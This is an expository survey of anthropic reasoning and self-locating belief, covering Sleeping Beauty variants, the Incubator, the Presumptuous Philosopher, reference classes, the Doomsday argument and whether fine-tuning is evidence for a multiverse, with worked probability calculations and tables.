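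To support 1/2 in SB-B, Lacki imagines Beauty finding a note against Long runs, written by a junior member of the team. The note should make her lean slightly towards Short, and Lacki says she can't do this if she began at 1/3. A thirder would answer that she does move towards Short, from 1/3 to a little above it, so the example does little to settle the question. The lack of a coin matters more, because Elga's argument for 1/3 relies on Beauty matching her credence to a known chance once she knows the day, and SB-B has no such chance. One can therefore be a thirder about the original problem and still answer 1/2 here.

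### Weighting universes within one theory

Azhar and colleagues take the thirder's side for a cosmological theory that gives each possible universe U a chance P(U). They consider an observer in a subjective state S, which means everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at that instant. Let n(U, S) be the number of observers in U who are in that state. Her credence that she lives in U should then be

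P(U | S) = P(U) × n(U, S) / [sum of P × n over all universes].

This is the rule that gave U2, the universe of Ben and Cal, a credence of 4/5.

To derive the rule, they suppose that someone outside the universe has numbered the matching observers in each possible universe 1, 2, 3 and so on. They then make two assumptions.

- If you know which universe is actual, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of its matching observers.
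- If you know your number but not which universe is actual, you should discard the universes with too few observers to include that number, and otherwise follow the chances.

Suppose a theory gives equal chances to a crowded universe with a million observers in your state and a lonely universe with one. The outsider tells you that you are number 1. Both universes have a number 1, so you should now think them equally likely. So before you were told, "crowded, and I am number 1" and "lonely, and I am number 1" must have had the same credence, *c*. If you are in the crowded universe, you are equally likely to have any number, so each of its other 999,999 positions also had credence *c*. At that point, you should therefore have thought the crowded universe a million times as likely as the lonely one. In the general proof, each position likewise gets a credence proportional to the chance of its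 universe, so a universe with *n* positions gets a credence proportional to *n* times its chance.

Azhar and colleagues note that the observer numbers play the part of the days of the week in Elga's argument, and say that the physicists they know are generally thirders. Someone who sides with Lewis will reject the assumption about known numbers. They start with 1/2 for each universe. Since you were certain to be number 1 in the lonely universe and had a one-in-a-million chance of it in the crowded one, learning that you are number 1 makes you almost sure that you are alone. The best argument for the assumption is the one Elga made about Monday. If you know which observer you are, and the coin or its cosmic equivalent was fair, it seems your credence should match the chance.

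In 2015, James Hartle and Thomas Hertog adopted the opposite rule, weighting each universe by its chance alone after excluding universes with no observers. Azhar and colleagues compare the rules in a model whose universes consist of red or blue boxes, each of which may contain an observer. The table gives an observer's odds of seeing red rather than blue when a universe with a million red boxes and a universe with a single blue box are equally likely.

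| Probability that a box contains an observer | Odds of red, chance alone | Odds of red, chance × observers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:1 | 1,000,000:1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000:1 | 1,000,000:1 |
| 0.000001 | about 632,000:1 | 1,000,000:1 |
| 0.0000001 | about 952,000:1 | 1,000,000:1 |

When observers are very rare, the red universe is nearly a million times as likely as the blue one to contain anybody, so the rules almost agree. As observers become common, both universes become almost certain to contain someone, and the red one loses its advantage under Hartle and Hertog's rule. It is strange that an observer should become less confident of seeing red because every box, whatever its color, is more likely to be occupied.

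### The Incubator

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) tests these ideas with a thought experiment called the Incubator. In one version, a machine in an otherwise empty world creates a person in cell 1 of a dungeon with 100 numbered cells, then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person in each of the other 99 cells. If it lands tails, the machine stops. You wake in a cell, knowing all this but unable to see the cell's number. Later you step outside and find that yours is cell 1.

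Under Self-Sampling, your credence in heads starts at the known chance of 1/2. You had one chance in a hundred of being in cell 1 after heads, and you were certain to be there after tails, so heads falls to

(1/2 × 1/100) / (1/2 × 1/100 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/101.

Under Self-Indication, there are 100 positions you could be in after heads and one after tails, so your credence in heads starts at 100/101. It falls to 1/2 when you see the number, because only one possible position then remains for each outcome.

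Bostrom rejects the answer of 1/2 both times, using a smaller version in which a mirror reveals the colour of a prisoner's beard. In the dungeon, he argues, any cell number other than 1 would prove that the coin landed heads. Since those findings would raise your credence in heads, finding the number 1 must lower it, so you must either start above 1/2 or finish below it.

Finishing below 1/2 has the same awkward consequence as Lewis's answer. The machine makes the person in cell 1 before it tosses the coin, so she could read her number before the toss. If Self-Sampling counts people who may exist later, she should then be 100 to 1 confident that a fair coin will land tails. Starting above 1/2 means being almost certain of heads merely because you exist. Dorr and Arntzenius, who accept 1/101, consider defending a start above 1/2 by treating your existence as evidence for heads. For this to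 work with every possible pair of populations, the probability of your existing would have to grow in proportion to the number of people, and with enough people it would exceed 1. They think a defender would do better to revise the Principal Principle, so that the ur-prior favours outcomes with many observers even when the chances are equal.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to Self-Indication replaces the coin with rival theories. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a fundamental theory to two candidates that they find equally plausible. Both imply a finite universe, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. When the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

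Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway, and the result favours the smaller universe. If the experiment gives a wrong answer once in a billion times, this result divides the philosopher's odds by about a billion. By those odds, the larger universe is still a thousand times as likely as the smaller one, so the philosopher should tell the physicists that the experiment gave the wrong answer.

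The philosopher's argument also requires the larger universe to contain about a trillion times as many people whose evidence matches ours, because Self-Indication counts only the people we could be, given our evidence. This will often be true in cosmology, because a universe with more planets of every kind has more planets like ours. It is false if both theories predict everything in our region and one only adds distant regions whose inhabitants see something quite different.

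Dorr and Arntzenius's version concerns a real scientific question, how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve in an arbitrary solar system. If spacetime is finite but very large, the answer makes an enormous difference to the expected number of observers. Suppose you initially find it equally plausible that life like ours arises in one solar system in 10^20 or in one in 10^10. Self-Indication then makes the higher rate ten billion times as likely as the lower one. Our failure to find any alien life counts against the higher rate, but hardly by a factor of that size, so Self-Indication implies that we should be confident that an average galaxy has many inhabited solar systems. Dorr and Arntzenius think abundant life is a reasonable hypothesis, but they find it absurd that we could all but rule out rare life when we know so little.

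Self-Sampling has the opposite problem, which Hartle and Srednicki raised with their Jovians. In the physicist Sean Carroll's version, two theories differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti, and Self-Sampling seems to let us reject the lizards without a telescope. Dorr and Arntzenius answer that the lizards make almost no difference if both theories also imply quadrillions of observers elsewhere. If both theories imply that nobody lives elsewhere, Dorr and Arntzenius accept that we can reject the lizards. They compare this to a theory on which most human-like creatures have DNA with three or more base pairs. Our discovery that we have two would clearly count against that theory, and they see no reason to treat our lack of scales differently. Under Self-Indication, the lizards are irrelevant because both theories predict the same number of people with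 our evidence.

Defenders of Self-Indication, such as the physicist Ken Olum, value it partly because it cancels the Doomsday argument. Joe Carlsmith, in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, admits that the Presumptuous Philosopher is a bad result, but thinks the objections to Self-Sampling are stronger. He thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion unless someone finds a better theory than either. One point in favour of accepting it is that a coin can produce the same presumption. Lacki asks whether an immortal Beauty, whose Long run lasts a trillion days, could ever believe the experimenters if they told her that the coin had landed heads. If they lie on one day in a million, a thirder should still think tails a million times as likely as heads. That sounds mad, but in the coin's case, at least, it matches how often she would be right. If they repeated the experiment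 many times, about a million of her awakenings with this news would follow tails for each one that followed heads.

### One theory or two

Azhar and colleagues accept weighting by number of observers within a theory but not between theories. They call the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion patently absurd, because any hypothesis could get a high prior just by adding the assumption that it produces a colossal number of observers. They think the number of observers should affect only what a theory predicts for us, not the theory's prior.

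Suppose the physicists in Bostrom's story discover a deeper theory, in which a random parameter takes one of two values in the first instant, each with probability 1/2. One value produces the smaller universe and the other the larger. Neither universe has changed in any way its inhabitants could observe, but the weighting rule now makes the larger one a trillion times as likely, which is the answer Azhar and colleagues found absurd.

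Their own medical example shows how this matters to someone inside such a world. Some people may carry a "jovian" gene that nobody can test for. Theory A implies a population of 100 million people without the gene and 100 billion with it, while theory B implies only 100 million people without it. No one has counted the population. A patient with a rare flu takes a new antibiotic that cures carriers in three days but gives everyone else a painful rash for a month, and she gets the rash. This had a probability of 1/1001 on theory A and 1 on theory B, so she should become much less confident of theory A. Her case can be compared with one in which there is a single theory, on which an ancient mutation had a 1/2 chance of producing A's population and otherwise B's resulted.

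| Source of the 1/2 | Credence in the larger population before treatment | After the rash |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally plausible theories | 1/2 | 1/1002 |
| One theory, with a chance of 1/2 for each population | 1001/1002 | 1/2 |

Azhar and colleagues could reply that this is more than a change of description. A theory with a random parameter includes a physical claim that two theories with fixed parameters lack, and that claim affects how often observers are right. With a random parameter, their imaginary list of universes contains both sizes, and nearly all the matching observers on it live in large ones. If instead one of two rival theories is true, every universe on its list is the same size, and observers who bet on the other size are all wrong. The difference is limited, though, because if the random process happened only once and produced the small universe, everybody who actually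 exists and bets on the large one is also wrong.

The weighting rule is harder to defend in a mixed case. Suppose chance and a law of nature are equally likely to have set the parameter. If chance set it, the crowded universe with a million matching observers and the lonely universe with one were equally likely. If a law set it, the two values are equally plausible. The outsider now tells you that you are observer number 1. Under the weighting rule, the probability of this news is about two in a million if chance set the parameter. If a law set it, the probability is 1 for the lonely universe and one in a million for the crowded one, or about one half overall. The odds of law against chance therefore rise from 1:1 to about 250,000:1. Learning your number would make you almost certain that the parameter was not random, and it is hard to see how your number could bear on that. The problem arises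 only because the rule weights by observers within each theory but not between theories. If you weight by observers everywhere, or nowhere, the odds stay at 1:1.

### Which prior the one half describes

Thomas gives a principled reason for treating chances as special. On his account, the Principal Principle applies to people whose evidence is fully self-locating, meaning that it picks out at most one centre in each possible world. Beauty has such evidence on Sunday, and again once she knows that it is Monday, so her credence in heads should be 1/2 both times. She doesn't have such evidence when she wakes, because her evidence then fits two centres in the tails world.

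Thomas can still work out what she should believe on waking. Her credence on learning that it is Monday must be 1/2, so HM equals TM. Suppose she learned instead that either the coin had landed heads and it was Monday, or it had landed tails and it was Tuesday. That would also leave one centre in each world, so the principle would again give 1/2, and HM equals TT. All three are equal and heads has 1/3. Unlike Elga, Thomas never assumes that matching centres deserve equal credence. The general result, for a hypothesis H, is

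credence in H = chance of H × (expected number of centres matching your evidence if H is true) / (expected number overall).

For tails, this is 1/2 × 2/1.5 = 2/3. For heads in the Incubator, before you see the cell number, it is 1/2 × 100/50.5 = 100/101. The formula matches the rule of Azhar and colleagues and shows exactly how the Principal Principle should change for people who are unsure where they are.

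Thomas acknowledges that the principle involves a kind of indifference, since it treats every description that locates you uniquely as equally good. Suppose Beauty has a hunch that it is usually Monday, and gives TM nine times the credence of TT. If she gives HM the same credence as TM, then learning that HM or TT is true will raise her credence in heads to 0.9. Thomas would say that she is ignoring a known chance. She could reply, as Al could in Coma, that the news links the coin to a question on which she already had an opinion. The argument therefore gives a thirder who distrusts indifference a different reason to accept it, but won't persuade someone who rejects both indifference and the principle.

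No chance process decides between rival theories, so Thomas asks what people mean when they call two theories equally plausible. They might mean equally plausible to someone with no idea who, where or when they are, or to someone who already knows their own place, as we normally assume. Thomas compares the second case to an angel in heaven who wonders how the universe will turn out before looking, and who already knows where he is. If the probability of 1/2 for each theory belongs to someone who doesn't know their position, then learning it can count heavily against the theory with more observers, as it did for the patient with the rash. If the 1/2 belongs to someone who knows their position, then the theories are equally plausible after learning it, and someone who didn't yet know it should have favoured the theory with the larger population.

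Thomas thinks many of our ordinary judgments are of the located sort, since we rarely consider what a completely lost person should believe. For those judgments, he extends the weighting formula from chance to rival theories, contrary to what Azhar and colleagues say. This removes the oddity about law and chance. It also removes some of the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence, because if each theory implies exactly one person with our evidence, the physicists can still give each theory a probability of 1/2.

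Duplicates bring the difficulty back, which Thomas calls the least satisfying part of his account. Suppose history was equally likely to contain 100 billion people or a million widely separated copies of those same people. You couldn't find out which copy you were by looking through telescopes. Your evidence could never be fully self-locating, and the formula implies that you should be a million times as confident in the world with the copies as in the world without them. Thomas accepts this conclusion. He adds that it won't disturb ordinary uses of chance, since a person's credence in a coin toss stays at 1/2 as long as the expected number of their duplicates doesn't depend on how the coin lands. In cosmology, the expected number of duplicates often depends on which theory is true.

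## Which observers to count

Self-Sampling is the only one of the three rules whose result depends on people you could not be. It divides the number of live centres by the number of all centres, and those people count in the denominator. Everyone counted there belongs to the reference class, and anyone who uses Self-Sampling has to decide who is in it. Under the other two rules, it makes no difference whether a dead centre was an observer.

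Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, illustrates the difference with an example involving chimpanzees. God tosses a fair coin. After heads he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10. After tails he creates the same ten humans and also chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You find that you are human. Both worlds have ten live centres, so Self-Indication and Compartmentalized Conditionalization leave your credence in heads at 1/2. Under Self-Sampling the answer depends on whether chimpanzees are in the reference class. If they are, the probability of being human is 10/10 after heads and 10/1,000 after tails, so your credence in heads rises to 100/101. If they are not, it stays at 1/2. Olum objects that you should not need a view about the mental capacities of chimpanzees to say how the coin landed, since you already know that you aren't one.

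Self-Indication needs a standard for who could be you. A reader commenting on *SIA greater than SSA part 1*, an online defence of the rule, points out that identifying "people in your epistemic situation" already requires judgement, for example about brains in jars that receive similar neural signals. But Self-Sampling needs the same judgement for the numerator of its fraction, and it also needs a reference class.

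### From every observer to exact duplicates

Counting every observer is the simplest policy, but we would have to define "observer". Hartle and Srednicki add that we belong to many classes in which we already know we aren't typical, such as compact objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms.

Bostrom came to prefer counting observer-moments. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he proposes the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were randomly selected from all those in its reference class. He imagines a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. The man can read about this arrangement on posters in both rooms. At any point he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in Room 1, because it contains twice as many of his observer-moments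 as Room 2. This holds however long a moment is, as long as all moments are equally long.

If we count moments, one person can belong to different reference classes at different times, and this led Bostrom to revise his view of the Incubator. In the version with beards, heads produces one prisoner with a black beard and one with a white beard, and tails produces only the one with the black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light with a mirror. If all these moments form one class, with one moment per prisoner per hour, one moment in two sees a black beard after tails and one in four after heads. A prisoner who sees a black beard should then lower the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Bostrom now puts the moments in the dark in one class and the moment that sees a black beard in a class of its own. A moment in that second class is certain to see a black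 beard on either outcome, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. He had earlier denied that the probability could be 1/2 both in the dark and after seeing a black beard, because a white beard would have proved heads. He now thinks this argument fails because moments in the dark and in the light have different information and may use different reference classes.

Dorr and Arntzenius count time instead, using a principle they call *proportion*. If H is a qualitative hypothesis on which the total lifetime of all observers is positive and finite, and F is any qualitative property, then

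C(I am F | H) = expected value, given H, of (observer-time spent being F) / (all observer-time).

C is any reasonable ur-prior. Suppose H allows two equally likely universes. In the small one, observers live 100 years in total, 50 of them on planets with a moon. In the large one, they live 10,000 years in total, 1,000 of them on such planets. The proportions are 0.5 and 0.1. *Proportion* averages them, as Self-Sampling does, so your prior probability of living on a planet with a moon, given H, should be 0.3. The large universe gets no extra weight for its size. If nothing else distinguished these observers, the rule that Azhar and colleagues use within a theory would instead pool the years from both universes and give 1,050/10,100, or about 0.10.

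At the other extreme, in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) define the ideal class as all observers with identical information, including their addresses and the names of their dogs. When these observers make a measurement, they get different results, and the probability of a result is the fraction of the class that gets it. Azhar and colleagues likewise count only observers in the same subjective state, partly to avoid deciding whether Neanderthals are enough like us to be included.

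It matters when we draw so narrow a class. If we include only people who share everything we know now, including the result we have just read, then everyone in the class is live. The factor is 1 for any world that contains us, and Self-Sampling turns into Compartmentalized Conditionalization, under which no measurement can count against a theory of a large enough universe. Both pairs of physicists and their colleagues therefore draw the class before the result comes in. Dorr and Arntzenius derive a more general version of this method from *proportion*. If E is your old evidence and E+ is your evidence after the result, then

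new odds of H1 to H2 = old odds × (expected share of E-time that is also E+-time, given H1) / (the same share, given H2).

The formula no longer includes the term "observer", so whether chimpanzees count as observers doesn't affect how much an experiment should change your odds. But the formula starts from your prior odds, and Dorr and Arntzenius also ask whether those were reasonable.

We have to widen the class again when we judge a theory by something we have long known. To explain the measured value of a constant of nature, Garriga and Vilenkin count observers who measured other values, although we know we aren't among them. Azhar and colleagues suggest imagining the time just before the discovery and counting everyone who shared our memories up to then. We also have to choose how much knowledge to set aside. Hartle and Srednicki ask how probable it was that we would find the cosmic background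 radiation at a temperature of 3 kelvin. The result is certain if "we" means people who measured 3 kelvin, but defining "we" as any object under 200 kilograms would include rocks. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) recommends counting all the observers we could be, given some chosen background information, but concedes that there is probably no single best way to choose that information.

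### Astronomers and citizens

If the right reference class depends on a person's evidence about themselves, two people who agree about the whole universe can rightly expect different things. Garriga and Vilenkin describe a universe with equal numbers of large and small civilizations. Nobody knows the size of their own civilization, but each has exactly one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal it. Suppose large civilizations have ten million citizens each and small ones have one million. Half of all astronomers live in large civilizations, so an astronomer should assign probability 1/2 to finding that hers is large. An ordinary citizen should assign 10/11, because ten out of eleven citizens live in large civilizations.

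The astronomer should advise the citizens to use 10/11 while she uses 1/2, since more of them will then be right. If she picks one citizen to be her friend, the friend's credence falls to 1/2, because the friend's chance of being picked was ten times lower in a large civilization, which exactly offsets the 10:1 odds.

Cosmologists face a similar choice. Some treat our civilization as a random pick from all civilizations, reasoning that measurement is a collective enterprise, and others treat each of us as a random pick from all individuals. Garriga and Vilenkin note that the results differ only if we don't know our civilization's size and that size is correlated with the quantity we are measuring. The three rules agree on this example because both kinds of civilization exist in the same world, so everyone is only counting the places they could be.

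### The Doomsday argument

The rules disagree again when each world has only one of the two populations. The Doomsday argument, which Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies Self-Sampling to the whole of human history. In Olum's version, about 60 billion people have been born so far. Either humanity will die out soon, with a total of 200 billion people, or it will last much longer and reach 200 trillion. You are roughly the 60 billionth. A random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having your exact birth rank in the short history and a 1 in 200 trillion chance in the long one. Learning your rank therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the short history by the ratio of the two populations:

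new odds (short : long) = old odds × 200 trillion / 200 billion = old odds × 1,000.

If you had thought that the short history had a probability of 1%, you should now give it

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.91.

Olum uses an example of Bostrom's to show how strange this is. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would cause great destruction on Earth without killing everyone. We decide that if it explodes, we will colonize space and increase the number of people who will ever live a thousandfold. The same reasoning then lowers the probability of the supernova from 90% to about 0.9%. This holds even if the star has already exploded and its light has not yet reached us.

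The factor of 1,000 also depends on the reference class. If the class includes 20 quadrillion extraterrestrials who exist in either case, the factor falls to about 1.01. If it includes only people with exactly your evidence, it excludes everyone with a different birth rank, and the factor is 1. Olum finds it odd that humanity's prospects should depend on people in regions that can never communicate with ours.

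Self-Indication cancels the shift whichever reference class is used. Olum, who credits the idea to the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks, first weights each history by its number of people, N, because you are more likely to exist in a history with more people. The probability of your birth rank in that history is 1/N, so the two factors cancel and leave the prior you started with.

| | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
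|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| After weighting by number of people | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| After learning your birth rank | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bartha and Hitchcock reach the same result in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They accept that, given that we exist, living now favours an early doom, but argue that existing at all favours a late one, and that in simple cases the two effects cancel. The result also follows directly, because each history contains exactly one person with your birth rank and therefore the same number of live centres.

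The middle row shows the drawback of this reply. Someone who didn't know their birth rank would have to be almost certain of the long history just because they exist, as the Presumptuous Philosopher is. *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* calls Self-Indication an ad hoc way out of the Doomsday argument. Olum answers that the alternative, Self-Sampling, contains an odd jump. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number. As that number shrinks, Self-Indication lowers your credence in heads smoothly towards zero. Under Self-Sampling, your credence stays at 1/2 down to a single person, then drops to zero when heads produces nobody.

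Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, argues that the cancellation does not require assuming Self-Indication. Someone who forgets the date should change their credences about the future drastically, and learning the date again should reverse the change. This fits the way we estimate the risk of extinction. People who estimate the chances of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war know what century it is, so their estimates already account for our early position, and applying the factor of 1,000 would use the same evidence twice. *Puzzles of Self-Locating Belief* (2021) likewise argues that the Doomsday conclusion disappears if we match the reference class to the background evidence behind our priors. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, also hold that we can consistently reject both the argument and Self-Indication. Anyone who makes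 the reference class narrow enough can take this position, but a defender of a wide class can still ask what someone who didn't know the date should have believed.

### Jovians and lizards

The same reasoning works across space. Hartle and Srednicki use the example of Jovians to argue that it is absurd, since it seems to let us rule out a huge population on Jupiter without looking. They also mention Christiaan Huygens, who assumed in 1698 that the Earth was a typical planet and concluded that the other planets must have inhabitants and something like water.

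Garriga and Vilenkin show that Self-Indication removes the problem just as it does for Doomsday. If there are 99 Jovians to each human, the theory with Jovians gains a factor of 100 because you exist and loses it when you find yourself on Earth. They adopt Self-Indication only for the sake of argument. Azhar and colleagues reject it as a way of comparing theories and attribute the problem to the choice of reference class. They argue that if we assumed we were typical of life on Earth, we would expect to be single-celled. Their principle doesn't apply to the parable because a human and a Jovian are not in the same subjective state.

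The patient with the rash comes from their attempt to build a version to which it does apply, by making two changes to the parable. Carriers of the "jovian" gene now feel exactly like everyone else, and the patient learns something new when the antibiotic fails. The failure had a probability of only 1/1001 if the "jovians" exist, so it is strong evidence that they don't, and this conclusion should not seem absurd. Azhar and colleagues note that doctors rely on the same assumption. According to a textbook, if 27% of the patients in a study died within five years of a heart transplant, the doctor should give the next patient a 0.27 probability of dying in that time, unless something marks that patient as different.

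Dorr and Arntzenius accept that we can sometimes rule out even Carroll's lizards at Tau Ceti, and they support this by comparing four theories. On all four, human-like creatures with five toes on each foot and DNA with two base pairs have the same tiny chance ε of evolving in any given solar system. The theories differ about which other creatures evolve.

| Theory | Other observers, with chance 10,000ε per solar system | Expected share of observers like us |
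|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 1 |
| T1 | Lizard-like creatures | about 1/10,001 |
| T2 | Human-like creatures with six toes on each foot | about 1/10,001 |
| T3 | Human-like creatures whose DNA has three or more base pairs | about 1/10,001 |

If the theories are equally simple, and the number of solar systems is finite but far greater than 1/ε, *proportion* favours T0 over each of the others by about 10,000 to 1. T3 repeats Dorr and Arntzenius's DNA comparison, where this result seems right. Some people may hesitate over T2 because we have always known how many toes we have. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the order in which we get our evidence shouldn't affect what we believe once we have all of it. If that is right, they say, there is little reason to treat T1 differently, unless the lizards have minds so alien that they may not count as observers.

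Azhar and colleagues would presumably stop somewhere along this series. They could consider what we knew before anyone had examined DNA, and perhaps what a child knew before she had counted her toes, but nobody who reasons like us was ever unsure whether she was a lizard. When there is no new evidence, they treat comparing theories as a choice of priors, for which they say there are no firm rules. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), Carroll argues similarly that we already know from our data that we aren't Jovians, so our existence implies nothing about whether they exist. On this view, a fact can be strong evidence for someone who discovers it and no evidence for someone who always knew it. That is a real weakness, and I think *proportion* is more convincing on this point, though it leads to a conclusion about lizards that most people find hard to believe.

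The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shares Carroll's intuition but thinks it is compatible with treating ourselves as a random pick. In *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, he points out that "Tau Ceti" is a name we gave to a star in our own sky. If we point at a star, call it "Psi" and wonder whether lizards live there, we are wondering whether lizards live near the star we are pointing at, and so somewhere other than here. If most observers are lizards and live far from us, we aren't likely to be lizards, and we learn nothing from finding that we are human.

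This diagnosis covers Jupiter too, but not T1, which names no star. It also leaves open which claims deserve equal priors. Suppose there are ten billion humans and perhaps ten trillion lizards, and nobody else. If we start with equal credence in "there are lizards at Tau Ceti" and "there are none", the fact that we aren't lizards doesn't change that credence. If we instead start with equal credence in two qualitative descriptions of the universe, one with lizards and one without, *proportion* gives us only a 1/1001 chance of being human in the universe with lizards. The claim that lizards live near a star in *our* sky then starts out about a thousand times less probable than its rival. So Thomas's question, whether the 1/2 is the credence of someone who knows their own place, arises here too.

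### How much is arbitrary

Dorr and Arntzenius admit that *proportion* is a schema, which yields a different principle for each meaning of "observer". Some meanings are clearly wrong. If "observer" meant "five-toed biped", no evidence could reduce your confidence that you are a five-toed biped. If the term included rocks, your evidence would count heavily against any theory with many rocks for each living thing. They expect no sharp line between these extremes. They would allow degrees of observerhood, or an average over several definitions, and they think reasonable people may differ.

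Small differences in how much an observer counts can change your credence a lot. Suppose that in Olum's case each chimpanzee counts as a fraction *w* of a human. The factor for tails is then 10/(10 + 990*w*). Your credence in heads is 0.50 if *w* is 0, 0.67 if it is 0.01, 0.92 if it is 0.1 and 0.99 if it is 1.

Dorr and Arntzenius compare the problem of defining "observer" to the preference for simple theories. Nobody has a uniquely correct measure of simplicity, yet scientists still trust their judgement when one theory is plainly simpler, and the meaning of "observer" could be worked out case by case in the same way. They add that the comparisons physicists have actually made come out almost the same on any sensible definition. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), however, finds that different combinations of reference class and assumptions about typicality can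 lead to the same prediction, so a successful prediction doesn't show which combination was right.

Choosing whom to count as an observer is like choosing a prior in one respect. "Observer" drops out of the formula for updating, so the choice affects only our starting credences, which evidence can correct. Opening the door of room 11 would settle Olum's coin toss whether or not we count chimpanzees as observers, and a good enough telescope could settle the question about Tau Ceti. But some cosmological theories differ only about regions that nobody here will ever observe. Two people who define "observer" differently may disagree about those theories by a factor of thousands, and no evidence we could get would resolve their disagreement.

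## A worked case: does a life-friendly universe support a multiverse?

Many physicists and philosophers think we already have evidence for other universes, even if we could never observe them. Life seems to be possible only if the laws of physics, some constants of nature and the conditions in the very early universe fall within extremely narrow limits. Our universe falls within them, so physicists call it fine-tuned for life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* lists the main reactions: accepting the fine-tuning as a lucky coincidence, waiting for a better theory to remove the fine-tuning, crediting a designer, or supposing that there are many universes with different conditions.

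If each universe independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing life, a lone universe is almost certainly lifeless, but ten million universes almost certainly include at least one with life. Both sides of the debate accept that the existence of life in some universe is therefore evidence for a multiverse. But we also know something more specific, that *our* universe contains life, and critics of the multiverse argument think this fact is no evidence for other universes.

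### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The philosopher Ian Hacking made this criticism in 1987 with a story about dice. A gambler is about to bet on how many times someone has rolled a pair of dice this evening, and asks to see the next roll first. It is a double six, which is rare, so the gambler concludes that there have probably been many rolls. But this roll had a 1/36 chance of being a double six however many came before it, so it is not evidence of how many there were. Hacking called the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy and attributed it to people who explain fine-tuning by a long series of earlier universes.

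In 2000, Roger White extended the charge to every kind of multiverse. He named our universe "alpha" and argued that, because universes arise like independent rolls of a die, alpha had the same small chance of containing life whether or not other universes exist. The fact that alpha contains life therefore doesn't support a multiverse. White added that we can't rely on the weaker claim that some universe contains life, because we have to use all our evidence. If I feel sick this morning, then someone in the room feels sick, which would be more likely if Adam, who is also in the room, had got drunk last night, but my feeling sick is not evidence that Adam got drunk.

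One reply is that the gambler could have seen any roll, whereas nobody can observe a lifeless universe. Goff, in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, explains White's answer with stories about a sleeper named Jane. In P. J. McGrath's story, an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and Jane wakes if anyone gets a double six. The probability that she wakes is about 0.03 with one player and 0.25 with ten, so her waking favours ten players over one by about 9:1. In White's version, each sleeper has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Jane's chance of waking is then 1/36 however many other pairs there are, so her waking is no evidence of how many there are. White thinks we resemble this Jane. If a different universe had been the one with life, other people would have lived in it, unless we were disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable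 home.

Jane exists before the dice roll, but we did not exist before our universe. Goff therefore adds a story in which Jane was conceived by IVF and learns that the doctor rolled dice first, having decided to fertilise the egg only on a double six. She has no reason to infer that other doctors were doing the same.

Bradley places fine-tuning on the other side of this divide, using a variant of the urn from the Sleeping Beauty argument. Tails still puts in one small ball and one large one, but heads now puts in a single ball that is equally likely to be either size. If the hole is too narrow for large balls, a small ball is certain to drop through after tails but has only a 1/2 chance of doing so after heads, so seeing one drop favours two balls. If the hole admits both sizes, the probability of a small ball is 1/2 either way. Bradley compares our observation of a life-friendly universe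 to a ball dropping through the narrow hole, because we could not have observed any other kind of universe.

These analogies differ in what they take for granted. Even in the IVF story, it's a given that Jane's egg existed and a doctor rolled dice for it, whether or not other doctors did the same. The dispute is over whether we may assume something similar about our own universe, so another analogy can't settle it.

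### What the name "alpha" hides

Isaacs and colleagues find a gap in White's argument where it treats alpha's chance of containing life as our prior probability that it does. Take their universes with labels on the outside, Universe One and possibly Universe Two, and suppose each has a 1/10 chance of containing life. Let "beta" name Universe One if it contains life or is the only universe, and Universe Two otherwise. Suppose beta is in fact Universe One. Its chance of containing life was 1/10. But if there are two universes, the prior probability that "beta contains life" is true is 0.19, the probability that at least one of them contains life, because "beta" names a universe with life whenever there is one.

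Using the name "alpha" raises an indexical question that is easy to miss. Roger can't see the labels, so he picks out alpha as the universe he is in, and nobody is in a lifeless universe. His prior probability that alpha contains life therefore depends on how likely he was, before any evidence, to be in each universe or in none, which the chances for Universe One and Universe Two don't determine. White later dropped the name and restated the argument in terms of what *I* observe. The evidence is then "I am in a universe that contains life", and the three updating rules apply to it.

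### Four universes and four colours

Isaacs and colleagues test the rules on a small model. There is either one universe, with prior probability 2/3, or four, with prior probability 1/3. Each universe is a single room holding at most one person, and it is black, white, red or green with equal probability, independently of the others. You find yourself in a black room, which represents all the ordinary detail of your experience. The probability that a room contains a person is *p*, which is 1 if life needs no fine-tuning and 1/10 if it does.

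With *p* = 1/10, the calculation under each rule is as follows.

- Compartmentalized Conditionalization uses the probability that somebody is in a black room. This is 1/10 × 1/4 = 0.025 with one universe and 1 − 0.975^4 = 0.096 with four, a ratio of 3.85.
- Self-Indication uses the expected number of people in black rooms. This is 0.025 with one universe and 0.1 with four, a ratio of 4.
- Self-Sampling uses the expected share of people who are in black rooms, counting the share as zero if nobody exists. The share is 1/4 on average whenever there are people, so only the probability that anyone exists matters. This is 0.1 with one universe and 0.344 with four, a ratio of 3.44.

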